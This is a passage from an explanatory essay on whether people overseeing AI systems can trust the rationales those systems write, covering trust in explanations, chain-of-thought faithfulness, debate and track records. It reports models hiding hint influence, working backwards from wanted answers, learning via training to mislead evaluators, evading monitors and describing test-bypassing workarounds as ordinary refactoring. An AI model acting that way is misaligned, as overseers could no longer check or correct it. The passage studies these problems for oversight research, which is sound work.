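When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers and judged 56 per cent correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36 per cent and judged 67 per cent correctly. Finding a trace helpful therefore made them more trusting but not more accurate. With summaries of the trace, participants similarly accepted 77 per cent of answers when they found the summary helpful and 25 per cent when they didn't, with almost no difference in accuracy. With one-sided and two-sided reasons, however, participants judged more accurately when they found the reasons helpful. For two-sided reasons, they judged 64 per cent of answers correctly when they found the reasons helpful and 51 per cent when they didn't. A feeling of understanding is perhaps more informative when the reader has had to weigh objections to reach it, although these subgroups are small.

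### When an explanation lets the reader check

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. If an AI system shows that 91 is not prime by giving the factors 7 and 13, the reader can multiply them and be sure, however the system found them. But if it predicts that a pump will fail within a year because the pump is old and vibrates, the reader can understand the reasons fully and still be unable to tell whether the prediction is right. Fok and Weld think that most tasks on which AI systems advise people are more like the pump prediction.

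This would explain why highlighting helped the factory inspectors. According to the text that Truss and colleagues showed their participants, the inspectors found 93 per cent of defects with the highlighting, up from 82 per cent, and worked no more slowly. An inspector doesn't have to trust the highlighting, because she can look at that part of the board and see whether a component is missing. Palod and colleagues cite another result that fits. In an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether these were right or wrong. Sources made people rely less on wrong answers, probably because a reader can open a source and check.

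The exam problems offer weaker support for Fok and Weld's account. Among participants who thought they might solve a problem given more time, those who saw only the answer judged 47 per cent of answers correctly, and those who saw reasons on both sides judged 64 per cent correctly. Among participants who said they could not solve it, the figures were 47 and 57 per cent. The account predicts that people with some ability to check will gain more from seeing reasons. It doesn't obviously predict that the others will gain at all, though someone who can't solve a problem may still notice an error in one step of a solution.

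The account also suggests how to write a better rationale for the dosing controller. It could say "The meter read between 98 and 104 litres on each of ten occasions when we ran exactly 100 litres through it" rather than "The meter is accurate to within 5 per cent". The chief engineer could then repeat the test in an afternoon with a tank, instead of having to take the claim on trust. This wouldn't explain the meter any better, and it might even give her less of a feeling of understanding, but her trust would depend on the meter rather than on the prose.

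But she can check only what is in the rationale. Ten successful tests with a tank would not lead her to ask whether the pipe runs full, and might make her less likely to ask.

### Whether experts are protected

Few of the participants in these experiments resembled a chief engineer. Truss and colleagues excluded people with doctorates to avoid specialists, and neither of the other two recent studies recruited professionals to judge work in their own field. Some of the evidence suggests that experts would do better. In the study by Fan and colleagues, participants who relied on their own knowledge distinguished much more sharply between right and wrong answers. Those with a bachelor's or master's degree lowered their trust in wrong answers by nearly 0.6 points, compared with 0.2 for the least educated group. But in an exploratory analysis, Truss and colleagues found that explanations raised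 trust more among participants with higher degrees, though this doesn't show that the extra trust was misplaced.

The most direct evidence on professionals comes from medicine. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. When the clinicians received predictions from a deliberately biased AI model along with explanations, their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. Afroogh and colleagues use this as evidence against explaining AI models to their users at all. The result shows that medical training and an explanation together were not enough to protect the clinicians from the model's bias. It doesn't show that the explanations caused the fall in accuracy, since the biased predictions might have misled the clinicians just as much without them.

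Experts can also overrate what they know about their own subject. Matthew Fisher and Keil found that graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their degree subject, apparently because they did not realise how much detail they had forgotten. An engineer who learned how flow meters work 20 years ago may likewise mistake her memory of having understood them for understanding them now.

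Even a great expert can give a bad explanation for a correct answer. Shiffrin and colleagues recall that in the 1690s Isaac Newton had to say which of three dice results was most likely: at least one six from 6 dice, at least two from 12, or at least three from 18. Newton calculated correctly that it was the first, at about 67 per cent compared with 62 and 60 for the others. He then explained this badly, by saying that somebody who needs two sixes can throw one and win nothing.

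That sounds right, but it would apply equally to coins. Somebody who needs two heads from 12 tosses can also throw one and win nothing, yet she is more likely to succeed than somebody who needs one head from 6:

$$1 - \frac{13}{2^{12}} \approx 99.7\% \quad\text{against}\quad 1 - \frac{1}{2^{6}} \approx 98.4\%.$$

Newton's explanation left out the probability of a six, which the answer depends on. A reader who checked his calculation would have found nothing wrong, and could have discovered the gap only by trying the explanation on a different case.

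Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warned in 2024 that AI would make such illusions more common in science. Researchers who use an AI model to predict a phenomenon may think they understand it more deeply than they do. They may also believe they are considering every hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI tools can test, and treat the tools as objective when the tools reflect the choices of the people who built them. Messeri and Crockett did not report an experiment. But an overseer could easily fall into the second illusion if an AI system lists the hazards of its own design. After carefully examining every hazard on the list, she might feel that she had examined every hazard there was.

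Others think scientists had this problem long before AI. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that Keil's findings about ordinary people may well apply to scientific thinking, and Shiffrin and colleagues claim that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do. The illusions they list include an explainer's belief that the listener has understood and a listener's belief that the explainer fully understands the subject.

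In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) is more hopeful, because science works despite these limitations. People don't need to hold a whole mechanism in their heads if they know whom to ask. That is a good defence of the chief engineer who relies on a technician for the meter and a chemist for the solution. That defence fails if each of them assumes that one of the others has checked how the parts work together.

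In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) doubts that scientists generally suffer from illusions of understanding. All explanations are incomplete, but a scientist who treats hers as provisional is not deceived about that. This is a fair objection to counting every gap in an explanation as an illusion. Heck recommends formal models and preregistration, in which researchers publish their predictions and methods before they collect data, because scientists can use both to discover their mistakes. A provisional attitude alone would not help the chief engineer discover hers, because she could sincerely accept that any explanation might be incomplete and still never think to ask whether the pipe runs full.

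## When the AI system itself writes the rationale

A reader can check the proof about the sawn chessboard without trusting its author, because she can see for herself that each domino covers one black square and one white one. The chief engineer can check the multiplication in the dosing rationale in the same way. But she is taking the AI system's word when it gives her a figure from a data sheet she hasn't seen, tells her that it looked for other hazards and found none, or tells her why it chose the design.

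### Reasons that move and reasons that justify

Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, which move somebody to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, give the example of John, who suspects he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because he knows the blood service will test it. His reason explains what he did but doesn't justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone at risk. Good reasons can also support an act that had some other motive. For example, the calculation about the meter would support a cap of 3.6 even if the AI system had copied that figure from other designs.

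Babic and colleagues think that people affected by an AI system's decisions need normative reasons, meaning reasons that justify those decisions. They compare an overseer to an appeal judge, who checks whether the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion are sound. The appeal judge doesn't try to find out what really moved the trial judge, who may have favoured the police because he used to be a prosecutor. In their view, people can trust a reliable model whose decisions are justifiable, even if nobody can explain how it works.

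This is right about any argument that is complete as written. But an appeal judge usually accepts the trial court's findings of fact, including its view of which witnesses were credible. She can ignore the trial judge's motives partly because she trusts him to have established the facts honestly. Babic and colleagues concede that evidence of a bribe would make a difference. The chief engineer often gets both the facts and the argument from the same AI system. If the system had a reason to favour a particular design, that could have affected which facts it reported.

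Another of their examples shows why motives can matter. They imagine a system for allocating donated organs that is fair and transparent, except that it lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Anyone who learned this would trust the system less. But a doctor who reviewed one patient's place in the queue might find good medical reasons for it and never suspect that the car had played a part. To discover that, she would need to see how the system works or compare many patients.

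### What it takes for written reasoning to be faithful

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) treats faithfulness as the degree to which the written steps correspond to the mechanisms that produced the answer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, set two conditions for a faithful step. The network's internal activity must encode what the step states, and that encoding must help to cause the output. A model could meet only the first condition. For example, it might encode the meter's error because the request mentioned it, but take its cap from a familiar design.

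A model writes its reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each word a model writes becomes part of the input for the next word, so a trace can influence the answer, which an explanation written afterwards cannot. But the influence may not be the one a reader would expect. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which a trace can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test:

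| What goes wrong | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|
| The model has already settled on an answer and writes reasons to fit it | Add a cue that changes the answer, and see whether the trace mentions the cue |
| Writing helps the model to compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Alter or delete part of the trace, and see whether the answer suffers as expected |
| The exact wording carries information that an ordinary reader can't see | Reword the trace without changing its meaning, and see whether performance drops |

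Anthropic used the first kind of test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a user's opinion about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the trace acknowledged it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The unfaithful traces tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a reader can't treat detail as a sign of honesty. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more but mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

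Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little.

A keyword search found signs of acknowledgement in about 87.5 per cent of the traces but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it. A keyword search is weak evidence for this, since final answers are usually brief and omit most things, and a model can mention a hint in its trace without acknowledging that it had any effect. Still, someone who sees only the final answer would miss many of these signs.

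Researchers can also find unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* looks for inconsistencies in how models answer ordinary questions. For example, a model might give the same answer to two opposite questions and justify it differently each time. Models that write long reasoning traces did this less than others but were not entirely faithful.

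### Working backwards from an answer

Anthropic's tracing of Claude's computations, which showed that Claude's account of carrying the 1 in 36 + 59 was false, also revealed a more worrying kind of unfaithfulness. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, its written reasoning was faithful, and the researchers could see it compute the square root of 64 as an intermediate step. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation of which they found no evidence. If they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and produced intermediate steps that would lead to that answer.

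The account of carrying the 1 was harmless because the schoolbook method gives the right answer anyway, but working backwards is dangerous because it can affect the premises. Suppose the plant's manager mentions that he would like a cap of 3.8 milligrams per litre. With a meter error of 5 per cent, the concentration could reach 3.99, just under the limit of 4. With an error of 8 per cent, it could reach 4.10. If the AI system found both figures in different documents and chose 5 per cent because it kept the result under the limit, the rationale would look the same as one that started from the better-supported figure. The chief engineer could follow every step, but to detect this she would need to know about the manager's remark or look up the meter's accuracy herself.

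A model may also be wrong about why its own actions work. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026), language models tuned compilers, which translate programs into machine code, and the settings used to train other models. When the models could observe little of what caused the results, their actions succeeded more often than their explanations were right, by 31 percentage points. When they could observe more, their explanations were right more often than their actions succeeded, by 30 points, because they often diagnosed a problem correctly but failed to fix it. The explanations were coherent in both cases. Two tasks are too few to establish a general pattern, but they show that a model can give a coherent but wrong explanation of a design that works.

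### Written reasoning as evidence in 2026

A trace can be useful without being completely faithful. If a model writes that it will skip a safety check, a monitor can raise an alarm even if the trace leaves out other things. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its trace monitoring would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if it had been running at the time.

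But researchers have to show that the trace itself helps. In one study, Li and colleagues gave models questions with hints attributed to an authority. A monitor that read the traces correctly identified when the hint had changed the answer. A simple rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so the traces may have added nothing.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in how much a monitor can learn from the model's traces, compared with earlier models. OpenAI had a second model, the monitor, answer questions about what Astra had done. The monitor saw only Astra's traces, only its actions and final answers, or all of these. Astra wrote shorter traces than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and left them empty or nearly empty more often. Most of the decrease disappeared when OpenAI compared long traces of equal length.

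The difference remained in two groups of tests. One group consisted of health questions to which the researchers could add a patient's opinion. Adding the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the trace contained an "independent-looking rationale". A doctor could read such a rationale, agree with all of it and never learn that the patient's opinion had influenced the advice. The medical reasons might still be good, but she would be counting the patient's opinion twice if she took the advice as independent confirmation of it.

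Astra's final answers to those questions cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. This reverses the pattern Young found, in which traces revealed more than answers, so an overseer with access to both the trace and the answer should read both.

The wording of a trace can mislead too. On coding tasks with no legitimate solution, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol was more likely to write that it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI does not regard this as proof of deliberate concealment, but Astra's wording would still make the trace harder for a reader to interpret. Astra can also do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning, and it sometimes escaped detection when OpenAI instructed it to evade monitors.

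OpenAI released Astra anyway, on the grounds that it was better behaved. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, it received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. Less informative traces could account for some of the fall if the simulation's monitor, like OpenAI's production monitor, read traces as well as actions. They probably don't account for most of it, because OpenAI found that highly destructive actions are usually visible without a trace. Traces matter more for subtle problems, such as deliberately poor safety research that looks like an honest mistake.

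Other developers have reported similar difficulties. Davies and Bearman note that Google DeepMind found its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though it still considered the traces readable and informative. Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models, but its tests also show unfaithful reasoning becoming less common as models improve. These claims are hard to compare because each company uses its own tests and none publishes full results on faithfulness. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that outside evaluators working inside the companies could test whether traces remain a reliable sign of harmful behaviour. Without such tests, an overseer should treat a clean trace as weak evidence that nothing is wrong, though an incriminating trace is much stronger evidence of a problem.

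### Rationales selected because people accept them

An honest rationale can be wrong, and so can one that faithfully reports how the AI system reached its conclusion. How much an overseer learns from finding a rationale convincing depends on how often she would find an unsound one convincing. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{accepted}) = \frac{P(\text{accepted}\mid\text{sound})\,P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{accepted}\mid\text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(\text{accepted}\mid\text{unsound})\,P(\text{unsound})}.$$

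Suppose that 20 per cent of the rationales an overseer receives are sound, and that she accepts 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the unsound ones. The chance that an accepted rationale is sound is then

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 69\%.$$

Now suppose that somebody trains the AI system to write rationales that overseers accept, and that unsound ones pass 60 per cent of the time. The chance falls to

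$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.8} \approx 27\%.$$

The overseer may be reading as carefully as before, and because she accepts more rationales, she may think the AI system has improved. If unsound rationales passed 90 per cent of the time, her acceptance would carry no information, and the chance would remain at the 20 per cent she started with.

This can happen without any training. If an AI system writes ten versions of a rationale for a bad design, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of convincing the overseer, the chance that at least one convinces her is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65 per cent. A system that could predict her reaction would show her that version. If it did the same for good designs, an accepted rationale would be sound only about 28 per cent of the time. In practice the effect would be smaller, because the ten versions would share the same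 flaw and their chances would not be independent, but an AI system can write far more than ten versions.

Real training does something similar. Developers often train language models by having people compare answers, then making the kind of answer they prefer more likely. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested how this affects people's judgement. Participants had a few minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text, or written a correct program. After the model was trained this way, participants approved of its work more often, but the work was no more accurate. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

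Without being told to mislead anyone, the models learned to support wrong answers to the questions with selective or invented evidence, and to write programs that were harder to read and passed the simple checks people tended to run. A 24-point rise in the overseer's acceptance of unsound rationales, from 10 to 34 per cent, would lower the chance that an accepted rationale is sound from 69 to 40 per cent. The participants were short of time, and a careful expert might have been misled less often, but overseers are often short of time too.

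The models Wen and colleagues used are now old, but later work on persuasion points the same way. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make its claims less accurate. In June 2026 another group led by Hackenburg reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

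Persuading someone to donate is a different task from convincing an engineer that a pump is safe, and a persuasive argument can still be true. But an overseer's experience comes mostly from arguments written by people. She may have learned that bad arguments for unsafe designs usually sound bad, because few human engineers write well enough to disguise them. She could not safely assume the same about arguments written by an AI system.

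Chacón Sartori connects this to Peter Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations, which would give the most understanding if they were true, and "likely" ones, which are probably true. Training on what readers find compelling favours lovely explanations. Readers often judge how likely an explanation is by how lovely it is, and this becomes less reliable the more its author has been rewarded for loveliness.

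### Whether judging safety research is easier than producing it

Some AI companies hope that AI systems will do much of the research on making later systems safe. People would then have to judge research they could not have produced. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, defended this plan in *Why I'm Optimistic About Our Alignment Approach* (2022), partly by arguing that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it.

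Many examples support him. Finding the factors of a large number takes much longer than multiplying them. People who could never build a telephone can tell a good one from a bad one. Researchers routinely review papers whose ideas would never have occurred to them, and a person shown an attack on a code can confirm that it works far more easily than she could have invented it.

Opponents answer that success is easy to recognise in all these examples, and that in other cases judging is harder than producing. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether any given program will, which is known as the halting problem. Codes are a less encouraging example when the question is whether a cipher is secure. Cryptographers spent decades learning which attacks to look for, and for most ciphers in use they still have no proof that every attack has been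 found. By the time they could judge a design well, they had done most of the work needed to produce a good one.

A second argument is that most convincing proposals may not work. Suppose that a million possible research proposals would convince a reviewer, and that 1,000 of them would work. An AI system that searched only for convincing proposals would produce a good one about once in a thousand attempts. The reply is that no real author picks at random from everything that would convince a reviewer. If the argument didn't depend on random selection, it would also show that nearly all convincing research by people is wrong. The chance that a convincing proposal works depends on how the author works and how good the reviewer is, and a better reviewer would find fewer than a million proposals convincing.

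The reply is good, but it is less optimistic than the original position. Reviewers are used to finding honest mistakes. They have relied on their colleagues' honesty without having to think about it, because few researchers design a paper to hide a flaw from reviewers. The success of peer review is therefore weak evidence of how well reviewers would judge work that training has selected for approval.

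Li and colleagues found some direct evidence that judging a model's analysis can be hard even with help. They had language models look for security flaws in short programs, and asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade the analyses. The jury saw the program, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer, but it marked as incorrect only 4 of the 34 analyses that human reviewers had judged incorrect. In one case, a model claimed that a program would reserve too little memory because its length count stops at a hidden end marker in the text. All three jurors accepted this, but the claim was wrong because the copying functions stop at the same marker, so the program copies no more than it counted.

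A stricter marking scheme made the jury reject almost everything. Two human experts with the same information agreed moderately well, so the task was possible. The jury's members were not the strongest models of 2026, and stronger ones might do better. But the result shows that a judge who has the right answer can still fail to see that an argument is wrong.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. An overseer can reject many good proposals, since an AI system can always write more, but she must avoid accepting a disastrous one. So she needs the strong claim that reviewers will hardly ever accept a bad proposal, and few people on either side think unaided reviewers can do that. The more modest claim is that people with AI assistance can judge proposals better than an AI system can disguise their flaws, which depends on how well the assistance works.

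### Debate between AI systems

One form of assistance is a second AI system that argues against the first. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two systems to argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, and rewarding whichever one persuades the judge. They hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than refuting one.

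At the water plant, one system might claim that the controller can't overdose the town. The other replies that the meter's 5 per cent error margin is a percentage of its largest measurable flow, not of the current flow. The first denies this. The engineer can settle the dispute by reading one line of the meter's data sheet, even if she hadn't thought of the ambiguity herself. Irving and his colleagues showed that, if both sides argue perfectly, a judge who can make only quick checks could in principle settle a class of problems believed to be far larger than the class she could settle from a single written argument.

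Experiments are encouraging when models argue against each other. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. The debaters could quote passages, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges reached 88 per cent accuracy, compared with 60 per cent without any help. The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive without further training, for example by having each write several arguments and using the one a model rated most convincing. This made the judges more accurate, whereas training a lone adviser for approval had made Wen and colleagues' participants less accurate. Persuasive but false arguments are less of a problem when an equally persuasive opponent is looking for the mistakes in them.

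Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a wider range of questions in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), with weaker models as judges. Judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. They also did clearly better with a debate than with no help when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Results were mixed on mathematics, logic and other questions where the debaters' only advantage was skill. An overseer of a very capable system would often be judging questions of this last kind.

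Debate also has a theoretical weakness, which Beth Barnes and Christiano called the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020. A dishonest system can offer an argument with so many steps that nobody, including its opponent, can find the wrong one. Suppose it claims that a certain 30-digit number is prime. It argues that the number has no factor in the lower half of the range up to about $10^{15}$ and none in the upper half. Its opponent knows that the number is composite, because it has found one of Rabin's witnesses, but a witness doesn't reveal the factors. It must challenge one half without knowing which is wrong. If the number has only one factor in the range, the opponent has to guess correctly about 50 times in a row to reach it, and its chance of doing so is about

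$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{50} \approx 10^{-15}.$$

The judge cannot tell this apart from a debate in which the argument was sound and the opponent's objections were groundless. In this example, the honest system could show her the witness. On harder questions, its evidence might be a pattern that it had learned from millions of examples and could not show to anyone.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras changed the rules to deal with this. One system divides its claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true instead of finding the false one. They proved that an honest system can then win without needing much more computing power than its opponent. The proof assumes that the argument is stable, meaning roughly that its conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities.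 Many safety arguments may not be stable, especially long ones in which small errors at each step add up. An overseer could reasonably require arguments to be stable.

### Training AI systems to be checkable

The other remedy is to train a system to write arguments that a reader can check. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using school mathematics problems with known answers. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. Training rewarded a larger model, the prover, for solutions that the verifier accepted, which had to be correct when the prover played a "helpful" role and incorrect when it played a "sneaky" one. The researchers then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

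Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became easier to check. As training went on, people who had not taken part in it, working under time pressure, also judged the helpful solutions more accurately, but they judged the sneaky ones less accurately. This is the same selection effect, here produced on purpose. Training only for correct answers, by contrast, had made solutions harder for people to follow.

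The prover trained to be legible solved fewer problems than one trained for correctness alone. An overseer might well accept that for a safety argument. A bigger obstacle is that the method needs many problems with known answers, because training rewards solutions that match them. School mathematics has many such problems, but nobody already knows the correct answers to questions about a new chemical plant or a new way of training AI systems. The overseer would have to hope that habits the prover learned on arithmetic carry over.

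By 2026, developers were also measuring legibility routinely. Davies and Bearman recommend using a language model, calibrated against human ratings, to score reasoning traces from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), and Google DeepMind already reports a score of this kind. The score measures only how readable a trace is, so a trace that works backwards from a hint could still score 4.

It is probably safer to train only the rationale that the overseer reads than to train directly on such scores or to penalise traces that contain alarming thoughts. Davies and Bearman warn that penalties for particular content can teach a model to hide its intentions without changing what it does. If the trace is left alone, the overseer can compare it with the rationale, but it may still become less informative. Astra's traces did, even though OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct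 pressure on them.

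## Trust based on track record instead of understanding

An overseer who suspects that an AI system writes its rationales to win her approval could judge the system by its results instead. Suppose it has designed dosing controllers for 200 other water plants, and none of those controllers overdosed anybody in its first year. The chief engineer seems to have good reason to connect the next one, whether or not she understands the argument about the meter.

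### The case for relying on results

People trust in this way all the time. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that most of what an educated person believes depends on experts whose evidence she has never seen and could not assess. She can have good reason to believe something because she has good reason to think that someone else has good reason to believe it. Experts depend on one another too. His example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have vouched for the whole experiment alone. Hardwig concluded that insisting on thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational, because a person who rejected everything she couldn't check would have less well-founded beliefs.

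Hardwig's chains of trust end with people who have the evidence and understand it. For an AI system, there may be no such people. Alex John London pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors often use treatments that nobody fully understands. They prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anybody discovered how it relieves pain, and they still don't know exactly why lithium steadies people's moods. London argued that where theories are incomplete, careful tests of whether a treatment works are a better guide than an explanation of why it should work.

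The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, reported in 1991, supports him. In the 1980s doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, and they had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, so the case for prescribing them was easy to understand. In the trial, 63 of the 755 patients who took one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. A doctor could have applied the argument to new patients and answered every question about it, but she would have had to count deaths to learn that it was wrong.

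Reliabilist philosophers hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. *Grounds for Trust* (2018), by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, applies this to computer simulations that nobody can follow step by step. It names four kinds of evidence that a simulation is reliable: checks on the program and its results, agreement between different models, the past successes and failures of similar simulations, and expert knowledge. This approach is only partly an alternative to understanding, since somebody has to understand the subject to carry out the checks or supply the expert knowledge.

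Shen (2022) argues in *Trust in AI* that being able to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for trusting it, while seeing its inner logic is neither. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first, then gradually learn to trust the device. Shen proposes giving users "behavior certificates", which are pieces of evidence about what a model does, and scoring each one on whether it is correct, relevant to the user's purpose and easy to understand.

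Shen makes a good case that insight into a model's workings is unnecessary, but his claim that running the model is sufficient is harder to accept. He distinguishes users who can test the model on a sample of the work they want it to do from users who can't get such a sample and must infer its behavior from other evidence. The chief engineer is usually in the second position, because she wants to know about next winter. Shen also grants that insight can reduce the data a user needs and help when she hasn't defined precisely what she wants.

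### Cross-examining the system

Nick Chater and Simon Myers, in an article for Warwick Business School, propose trusting AI systems the way we trust colleagues, whose brains we can't inspect either. We would ask for reasons, change the assumptions and look for contradictions over many conversations. They accept that people often invent explanations for their own behaviour without realising it, but think this does little harm because other people test the explanations. They think users should also keep testing an AI system's explanations after its release.

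An overseer should check for consistency. If the AI system says on Monday that the meter reads 5 per cent high and on Tuesday that it reads 8 per cent high, she has caught a mistake with little effort. But a false account can also be consistent. Claude could describe carrying the 1 whenever somebody asked how it adds, and get every detail of the schoolbook method right, without that being how it adds. Chater and Myers themselves warn that a capable system could pass all these checks while being unreliable or deceptive.

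Cross-examination probably also works better on people than on language models, because a human liar has to remember what she said last week, while a model can have the whole conversation in its context. The method is most useful where the overseer can work out the right answer herself. If she asks what happens when the meter reads 20 per cent high, she can check the reply against her own calculation of 4.32 milligrams per litre, but then she relies on her own understanding as well as on the system's consistency.

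### What a clean record shows

The calculation that called for about 3 billion tests to support a limit of one failure in a billion works for other limits too. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of a clean record falls to 5 per cent when $pn$ is about 3. So after $n$ trials without a failure, an overseer can say with 95 per cent confidence that

$$p \le \frac{3}{n}.$$

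The confidence level means that if $p$ were above the bound, a record with no failures would occur less than one time in 20. For the 200 water plants, the bound is 1.5 per cent. The record is therefore compatible with one plant in 67 overdosing its customers each year, which makes it much weaker evidence than it first seemed. To support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million, the engineer would need about three million trials without a failure.

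A controller that sets the dose once a minute makes three million decisions in less than six years. But those decisions aren't independent, because a stuck meter would spoil every dose until somebody repaired it. If it is fairer to count each day as one trial, one plant would need about 8,200 years to complete three million trials. A popular language model can answer three million questions in a few hours, so its developer can measure rare failures well if they are easy to see and do little damage. Nobody can measure the rate of catastrophes this way, because even one would be unacceptable.

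Bloomfield and Rushby therefore distinguish making AI systems more reliable, at which they think much recent work has succeeded, from assurance, which requires a justified claim that failures will stay below a stated limit. The difficulty is older than modern AI. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered somebody who starts out regarding every possible failure rate as equally plausible and then sees a program run for $t$ hours without failing. For that person, the probability that it will run for another $s$ hours without failing is

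$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failing therefore has only a 50 per cent chance of running for another thousand without failing. For a 99 per cent chance, the record would have to be 99 times as long as the period ahead. Makers of critical aircraft software have to claim less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and a record that supported this claim would have to cover more than 100,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini also doubted that proofs, good working methods or expert judgement could provide the rest of the evidence needed, so their result does not justify simply replacing the record with understanding.

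Combining two systems reduces the testing needed only if the engineer can assume that they fail independently. If each of two controllers fails on one day in 1,000, and they fail independently, both fail on one day in a million. She could establish the first figure for each controller in a few thousand days. But if one controller's failure gives the other a one in ten chance of failing too, both will fail on one day in 10,000. To show by testing that joint failures are as rare as independence implies, she would again need three million days. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They had good reason to doubt independence. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 programs, written separately to the same specification, on a million test cases.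 The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Engineers can learn more from a record by studying its details. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) describes a discipline in which engineers investigate incidents and near misses and analyse failures, as well as compiling statistics. The formula above counts a day on which the chlorine reached 3.95 milligrams per litre as a success, but an engineer who knew that the maximum under the rationale is 3.78 would recognise at once that something was wrong.

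### Conditions the record does not cover

The bound of $3/n$ also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of future use. Suppose the controller has run for 3,000 days without an overdose, which limits the failure rate to one day in 1,000. If one day in 100 next year will bring a condition that the record never included, and the controller might always fail in that condition, the overall rate could be as high as

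$$0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 1 \approx 1.1\%.$$

Another 3,000 days in the old conditions would barely change this, because they could reduce only the first term.

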